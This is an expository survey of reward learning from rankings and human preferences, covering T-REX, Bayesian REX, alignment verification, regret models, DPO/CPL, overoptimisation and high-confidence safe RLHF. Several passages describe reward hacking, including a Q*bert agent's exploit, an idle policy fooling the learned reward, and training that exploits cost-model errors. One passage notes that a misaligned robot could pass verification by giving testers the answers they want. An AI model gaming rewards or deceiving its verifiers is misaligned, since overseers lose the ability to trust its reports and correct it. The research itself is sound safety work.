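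For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings of partly trained agents, ranked by their true scores. They hid the on-screen score from the network. T-REX beat the best recording in seven games, scoring 221 against the recording's 32 in *Breakout* and 587 against 84 in *Enduro*. In *Hero* it scored 0 against 13,235. Its largest gain, 32,346 against 800 in *Q\*bert*, is doubtful evidence that it understood the game, because the learned reward tracked the true score poorly and the agent had found a repeatable trick of luring an enemy off the edge. These T-REX scores are from the best of three training runs. On two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, T-REX travelled further than the best recording at all three levels of demonstration quality. On the four-legged Ant, it fell short at one of two levels.

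Human rankings are less accurate than rankings by true score. When paid online workers compared the Atari recordings, their majority answers were right for 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

D-REX does not need the human ranking. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) train a policy to copy the demonstrator, then make it act at random, for example 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. They assume that more noise means worse behaviour, so they can generate as many ranked recordings as they like. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, by 77% on Hopper and 418% on HalfCheetah, but did worse than it on *Pong*.

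The paper also proves why rankings help. Each comparison rules out part of the space of possible weights. If the parts ruled out were random, seven comparisons would eliminate more than 99% of the space, although nobody can arrange this in practice. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more complex tasks. Brown and colleagues found a nearly steady decline on their nine tasks, but these were games and simple simulated robots. The 2026 paper also points out that T-REX and D-REX fix the reward function before RL begins, so the agent may reach situations where nobody has tested that function.

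### Bounds fast enough for video games

T-REX returns a single reward function without measuring how uncertain it is. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, which uses the logistic ranking model as the likelihood in the Bayesian method. The likelihood of a ranking depends only on the total reward predicted for each recording, so MCMC no longer has to solve the game at every step.

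The team trains a network to turn each screen into 64 numbers, using the rankings together with tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next screen or the player's last action. They then freeze the network and treat the reward as a weighted sum of those numbers, $R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$. Because they add up the features of each recording only once, testing a new set of weights takes just a few multiplications. They drew 100,000 samples of the weights in about five minutes on a laptop. Ordinary Bayesian IRL would have needed more than ten hours on a graphics processor to draw one sample.

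Evaluating a policy takes just as little computation, because its average feature totals give its return under every sampled reward function. Bayesian REX reports the fifth percentile of those returns as a lower bound. In *Beam Rider*, Brown and colleagues noticed that longer games tended to have higher true scores, so the learned reward might simply increase with every extra step. To test this, they tried a policy that does nothing and survives until the emulator times out, scoring zero in the real game. Its average predicted return was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best trained policy they tested, so an engineer who looked only at the average would have picked it. However, its fifth percentile was −1,557.

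The results for *Breakout* are less flattering:

| Policy | True score | Predicted mean | Lower bound | Lower bound after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest trained policy | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Strongest trained policy | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |

At first the bound ranked the idle policy above the weakest honest one, and it was too low for the best player, whose games were unlike any in the recordings. Adding one ranked game each from the idle policy and the best player corrected both errors. A low bound can therefore mean that a policy is bad or only that it plays differently from the recordings, and a person has to check which.

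### Choosing a cautious policy and testing a finished one

Value at risk says nothing about how bad the worst 5% of cases are. *Conditional* value at risk (CVaR) is the average over those cases, and it is also much easier to optimise. BROIL, the method of Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, looks for the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_R[\rho(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}[\rho(\pi,R)],$$

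where $\rho(\pi,R)$ is the policy's return under a reward function drawn from the posterior. In a factory example, the cost of neglecting an ageing machine is usually small but occasionally enormous. With $\lambda=1$ the policy never replaces parts. With $\lambda=0$ it always replaces them in the oldest machines and sometimes does so earlier. Users have to choose $\lambda$, and the paper states plainly that BROIL does not guarantee safety. The original needs a known environment with a finite list of situations, a limit that *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) removed.

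In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a short list of questions that shows whether a finished robot is aligned. They call a robot $\epsilon$-aligned if its policy loss under the person's reward function is at most $\epsilon$ from every starting situation. For exact alignment ($\epsilon=0$), they prove that a short test exists if the tester can ask about the robot's rewards, its estimates of future return or its preferences between recordings. If the tester can design the environments, watching the robot in two of them can be enough to verify alignment in infinitely many others. The proof for exact alignment assumes that the robot acts optimally for some reward function built from the same features as the person's. It also assumes that the robot answers truthfully, so a misaligned robot that gave the answers the tester wanted would pass.

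### How far to trust the guarantee

The Bayesian REX paper warns in its conclusion that its bounds are safe only if the features are good, the rankings are accurate and MCMC has explored the posterior properly. Other researchers, including Brown, have since questioned these conditions.

Features can mislead a reward network even when they include all the relevant information, as Tien, He, Brown and colleagues showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained reward networks on 52,326 simulated preferences in three robot tasks, and the networks predicted unseen preferences with 93% to 98% accuracy. Policies trained on these networks succeeded 10% of the time at reaching a target, 60% at feeding a patient and 1% at scratching an itch, while policies trained on the true reward succeeded 83%, 99% and 97% of the time. In the feeding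 task, nearly every recording approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned that further back is better, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

These were single reward functions without bounds. A posterior might have exposed the problem, but only if some of the sampled reward functions could represent the right answer. A weighted sum that includes the signed distance to the mouth but not the absolute distance can't give the mouth the highest reward. Every sample would be wrong, and the bound could be wrong too, even at a high confidence level. Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant features from the reaching task helped a great deal, and recommend collecting more varied data and asking the person more questions. The two extra rankings in *Breakout* are a small success of that kind.

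The model of human choice has drawn the heaviest criticism. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that for the standard models, including the one in Bayesian IRL, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. For example, suppose we add to a reward function a bonus for entering certain situations and a matching penalty for leaving them. The two cancel if the person discounts the future exactly as the model assumes, so behaviour stays the same however large the bonus. But if the assumed discount factor is slightly wrong, they don't quite cancel, and a large enough bonus makes the difference between them large.

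In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also found that small, adversarially chosen biases can ruin the inference. But they showed that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows only in proportion to the error in the human model. Skalse and Abate reply that one of those assumptions, a unique best-fitting reward function, usually fails, and that Hong and colleagues' measure of error can be tiny for two reward functions that rank all policies in opposite orders.

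Skalse and Abate's theorems cover the worst case and measure whether two reward functions rank *all* policies alike. The 2017 bound concerns the loss of one policy, which can be small even when the inferred reward is wrong in other respects. Restricting the reward to a few features may also rule out the troublesome bonuses, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, but then the true reward must be one of those still allowed. Their result therefore shows that a nearly correct model of people isn't automatically good enough, but it doesn't show that the bounds usually fail.

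*Human irrationality* (2021) reports experiments in which wrongly assuming the standard model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far off to notice, and the robot concludes that the nearby one must be about as good. Brown and Niekum found a milder version of this problem. When their simulated demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time, the bounds were often too low with the trust parameter $c$ set to 50, but values between 1 and 10 worked well. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong value of this parameter does no harm by itself, but their theorem assumes that the robot knows the person's policy exactly and that the rest of the model is right. With a handful of noisy recordings, too much trust makes the posterior too narrow. Learning from rankings avoids modeling each action, but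 it requires assuming that people judge a recording by its summed reward.

The 59-sample calculation requires independent samples, but successive steps of a random walk are strongly correlated. Keeping only every twentieth step reduces this problem. A more serious problem occurs when the walk never reaches part of the posterior. Suppose the demonstrations fit two groups of reward functions, one in which puddles are a nuisance and one in which they destroy the robot, with nothing plausible in between. A walk that takes small steps may stay in the first group throughout, and the bound will then be too low however many samples it uses. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency* cites a proof that Bayesian IRL explores its posterior quickly, but Bayesian REX uses a different likelihood, and its developers list fast exploration as an assumption. They also had to make the steps ten times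 larger for *Seaquest* than for the other games.

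## What human preferences reveal, and training on them

T-REX, Bayesian REX and most RLHF systems assume that a person shown two clips tends to pick the one with the higher total reward, called the *partial return*. This total doesn't account for where the clip ends up.

Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. One clip shows an agent taking three steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking three steps away. Both have a partial return of −3, so if the assumption were right, people would be indifferent between them, which seems unlikely.

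*Regret* measures how far a clip falls short of optimal behaviour from the same starting point. When actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from situation $s$. At the start that is −5. Three steps towards the goal leave two to go, so the regret is $-5-(-3-2)=0$. Three steps away leave eight, so the regret is $-5-(-3-8)=6$. If people choose between clips by the logistic model that T-REX uses, partial return predicts an even split here, while regret predicts that 99.8% of answers will favour the first clip.

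Luck also affects the two measures differently. A winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but the general definition of regret scores the decision to buy it, which was bad regardless of the draw. If chance plays no part, both measures rank whole runs the same way when the runs start in the same place and continue to the end of the task.

### Which model fits people better

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell, Niekum and colleagues proposed the regret model and tested both models on people. They taught online workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep and pays a dollar or two for each step. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

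Because the team had set the rewards, they could calculate both measures for every clip and see which predicted people's answers better. They scored each model by its average cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answers people chose. A coin toss scores 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. Neither model fits closely, since those losses amount to giving the actual answer a probability of about 54% under partial return and 57% under regret.

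The test did not favour the regret model, though. The team designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route, which put the regret model at a disadvantage because it assumes people recognise optimal behaviour. They also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial-return model, because the reward functions it had learned from the first batch led to worse driving than random moves. With both batches, agents trained under the regret model drove near-optimally more often when data were scarce, and agents trained under either model always did so when data were plentiful. But this was a single game, and the workers had just learned its exact rewards, which nobody can teach to a person rating a chatbot.

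Knox and colleagues also prove that regret-based preferences contain enough information to recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between all possible clips of a given length. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal clips rank first. Together, they include every optimal action in every situation. Any reward function that reproduces all the preferences must rank the same clips first, so it must have the same optimal policies.

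Even an unlimited number of preferences based on partial return may not contain this information. In the five-step example, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes it from -1 to 1. Every three-step clip that ends before the goal gains 6, so preferences between these clips stay the same, but the best policy is now to wander forever.

Gambles cause another failure if people answer without error. Suppose someone can take a safe 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. People who judge by partial return rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. They would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, so their answers can't show that the gamble is worth taking at 11 but not at 9.

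Learning with regret takes a lot of computation because, as in Bayesian IRL, the algorithm would have to solve the task again whenever it adjusts the reward. The team avoided this with an approximation built from a fixed set of policies, and tested it in small grids.

### What an algorithm learns if it assumes the wrong model

If people judge by regret, most RLHF has been built on a false assumption and has worked well anyway. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. Under either model, a person compares two clips by adding up some number for each step. The algorithm finds the numbers that best fit the preferences and treats them as rewards. But if people judge by regret, the numbers that fit are the *optimal advantages*,

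$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

which say how much worse each action is than the best one available. In the five-step example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0. A step away has −2, because it costs 1 and makes the remaining trip one step longer.

An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still heads for the goal. Knox and colleagues prove that this mistake leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as the best action in every situation scores exactly 0. It can also speed up learning, since each step's score already shows whether the step was right. But RL is unnecessary, because the agent could just take the highest-scoring action.

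In practice the algorithm only estimates the scores, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change the preference between clips of equal length. If the estimates in the example are 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. The agent then gains 1 each time it steps back and forth, so it never finishes. If the scores are too low, an agent may rush to end a task it should continue.

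The team compared RL on the learned scores with taking the highest-scoring action, in 1,080 runs on small grids. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the team's account of loops correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. The problem shrinks if the training clips include steps after the task has ended, with the reward for those steps fixed at zero. This pulls the best score in each situation towards zero, but not all the way.

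The same paper reinterprets how developers trained ChatGPT and similar systems. The developers treated each reply as a separate one-step task, as if nothing later in the conversation mattered, and Knox and colleagues see no justification for that. But if raters judge by regret, the learned score is a reply's advantage, which already accounts for the rest of the conversation. This interpretation leaves the code unchanged, but it requires raters to consider where a reply will lead, and the delivery game can't show whether they do. Knox and colleagues warn against relying on the partial-return assumption, because a bias towards ending or prolonging a task matters when RLHF is the main safeguard on language models, as it was in 2023.

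### Changing how people answer

Another way to close the gap is to change the answers people give. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three methods for this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, work done partly in Niekum's lab.

They first displayed each clip's regret or partial return next to it, with about 40 people in each group. Both displays moved people's choices towards the intended model. This shows only that people can be influenced, because a real system doesn't know the true reward and so couldn't calculate these numbers.

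Next the team trained people to work out one of the two measures themselves, with ten people per group. Both groups again moved towards the intended model. The regret group's answers produced better reward functions, but the partial-return group's produced worse ones, which the team attributes to the limits of what can be learned from partial return. When people moved to a different game, the partial-return training still affected their choices and the regret training did not. The team suspects that calculating regret had tired the regret group out. The untrained group was also already close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

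The simplest intervention changes only the wording of the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", one group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small, and only the first rewording's was statistically significant. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to make people consider where a path ends significantly moved their preferences towards regret instead.

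One objection is that this fits people to the algorithm, when alignment is supposed to do the opposite. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express what they want. They also point out that every way of asking influences the answers, including "Which path do you prefer?" That defence works in the delivery game, where the experimenters set the rewards and could check the result against them. With a chatbot there is no such check, so it would be hard to tell whether training had made raters clearer or had replaced their judgement with the developer's. The objection is stronger against another of the paper's suggestions, that developers might choose a preference model because it makes the computation easier, even if they had a perfect description of how people choose.

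### Training on preferences without RL

The regret model also led to a simpler training method. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, with Niekum among them, avoid calculating regret by using a form of RL that rewards a policy for staying somewhat random as well as for its return. In that setting the optimal advantage is proportional to the logarithm of the optimal policy's own probabilities:

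$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much randomness is worth. They substitute this into the regret model, and the reward function drops out. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{S^+}}{e^{S^+}+e^{S^-}},\qquad S^{\pm}=\sum_t\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t^{\pm}\mid s_t^{\pm}).$$

The plus sign marks the clip the person preferred and the minus sign the other one. For one-step clips with $\alpha=1$, a policy that gives the preferred action a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.3 predicts the person's choice with probability $0.6/0.9$, or 67%. Training raises this probability across all the comparisons. The scores here can't all shift by a constant, because a policy's probabilities must sum to 1. Given unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, the method provably finds the optimal policy.

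*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular method for training language models, appeared earlier in 2023 and is a special case of Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which extends the idea to behaviour over many steps. In DPO, each clip is a single reply, both replies answer the same prompt, and the loss measures probabilities relative to the model's probabilities before training.

The team tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. When the policies being trained received the robot's exact state and each clip appeared in only one comparison, CPL beat the earlier methods on five tasks. With camera images, it did about as well as P-IQL, an RL-based method, but trained 1.6 times faster and had less than a quarter of the parameters.

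A program had generated all these preferences from regret, as CPL assumes. Results were mixed with 100 or 500 preferences from real people on simulated walking and hopping robots. CPL scored 109 against P-IQL's 89 on one hopping task, but 48 against 72 on one walking task. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking preferences don't fit the regret model well because they came from one person following rules set in advance.

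### Overoptimisation without a reward model

In ordinary RLHF, the learned reward only approximates what people want, and optimizing it too much can make a model worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect by using a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. DPO and related methods have no separate reward model, so one might expect them to avoid the problem.

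In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, including Niekum, found that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven limits on how far the model could drift from its starting point. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the model's summaries beat the human-written ones.

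As the models drifted further, their win rates rose and then fell. When the limits on drift were loose, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest held up better and showed little or no decline when trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers. Penalizing long summaries did not fix the problem. A developer could not easily spot the peak during training, because neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was a good indicator of summary quality.

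The curve that Gao and colleagues had used for ordinary RLHF also fitted these results:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has drifted, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Quality peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. A parabola in $d$ fitted about as well, so the match is weak evidence that the two kinds of decline have the same cause.

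Rafailov and colleagues point to a different cause. A preference data set contains a tiny fraction of possible replies, and the loss depends only on those. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The loss is lowest whenever those two answers are equally likely. A policy that gives each 50% achieves this, but so does one that gives each 0.5% and the unrated third answer 99%. When the team trained small networks on an artificial task of this kind, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

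CPL has the same weakness. Hejna and colleagues counter it by giving the rejected clip less weight in the loss, which favours actions that appear in the data. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models above 6.9 billion parameters. The milder decline in their largest model is encouraging, but three sizes are too few to show that the problem disappears with scale.

### Safety guarantees for language models

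A single score for helpfulness and harmlessness lets a gain in one make up for a loss in the other. Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues published in 2023, asks raters which reply in each pair is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. It trains a *reward model* on the helpfulness judgements and a *cost model* on the harmfulness judgements, then maximises average reward while trying to keep average cost below a limit. But it does not guarantee that the finished model meets the limit.

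Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test. Niekum and Philip Thomas supervised the work, and the method is called HC-RLHF. It sets aside some prompts before training and trains the model against a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, so that it will probably pass. The finished model then answers the $m$ prompts that were set aside, and the cost model scores its replies. From their average $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the test computes an upper bound on the true average cost:

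$$U=\bar C+\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The chance that it returns a model over the limit is at most $\delta$.

In an invented example, the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10 and $\delta$ is 0.1. With 4,000 test prompts, $U$ is about −0.3 and the model passes. With 100 prompts, $U$ is about 0.8 and the same model fails, because the sample is too small to rule out that it is unsafe.

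In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, and $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would still produce no unsafe models about 4% of the time. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show the test rejecting an unsafe one. On LLaMA3.2-3B, the team tried five limits once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' replies to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. It rated them less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29.

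This guarantee covers average cost, so a model can pass while giving a few terrible replies. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, including Niekum, therefore compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally the new model would have *first-order stochastic dominance* in safety: its median reply would cost no more than the reference model's median reply, its worst 1% would start at no higher a cost, and so on at every point. Their method, RAD, trains the model under the constraint

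$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of replies stay at or below, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. The weights $w$ let a developer emphasise the worst replies. Putting all the weight on the top few per cent, for example, targets conditional value at risk.

The constraint encourages dominance but doesn't guarantee it, because it adds up the improvements and ignores any deterioration. With equal weights and $\kappa=10$, the value used in the experiments, a model that cut the cost of its mildest 60% of replies by 20 points would satisfy the constraint ($0.6\times20=12>10$) even if its worst 1% became more harmful. The paper's guarantee of lower risk therefore holds in full only if no part of the distribution gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues say that any deterioration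 typically shrinks towards zero as training converges. Unlike HC-RLHF, RAD has no final test on held-out prompts.

They used RAD to train seven versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each with different weights. By the cost model's scores, 55% of replies were safe before this training and 93% after Safe RLHF. RAD's versions ranged from 88% to 97%, and two of the seven, including the one with equal weights, scored below Safe RLHF. The version aimed at the worst cases had the highest share of safe replies, 97%, but it was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost.

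The team also used HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Five of the seven versions beat Safe RLHF more often than they lost to it. The version with the clearest lead won 30% of comparisons, lost 21%, and tied the rest.

Both methods define harm as the output of a cost model trained on human preferences. If that model assigns a low cost to a dangerous reply, the reply counts as safe during training and again in HC-RLHF's final test. More test prompts would reduce sampling error but would not correct the cost model's mistakes. Training may even steer the model toward replies that exploit these mistakes, as it does with a learned reward.

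The HC-RLHF theorem takes the cost model as given. Its developers discuss two other requirements, that the average cost be roughly normally distributed and that users send the same kinds of prompts as in training, and they warn that people may reword harmful requests to evade detection. The RAD paper also states its results in terms of the learned cost. Its HarmBench test is a partial check of that cost, because neither the prompts nor the judge was used to train the cost model.
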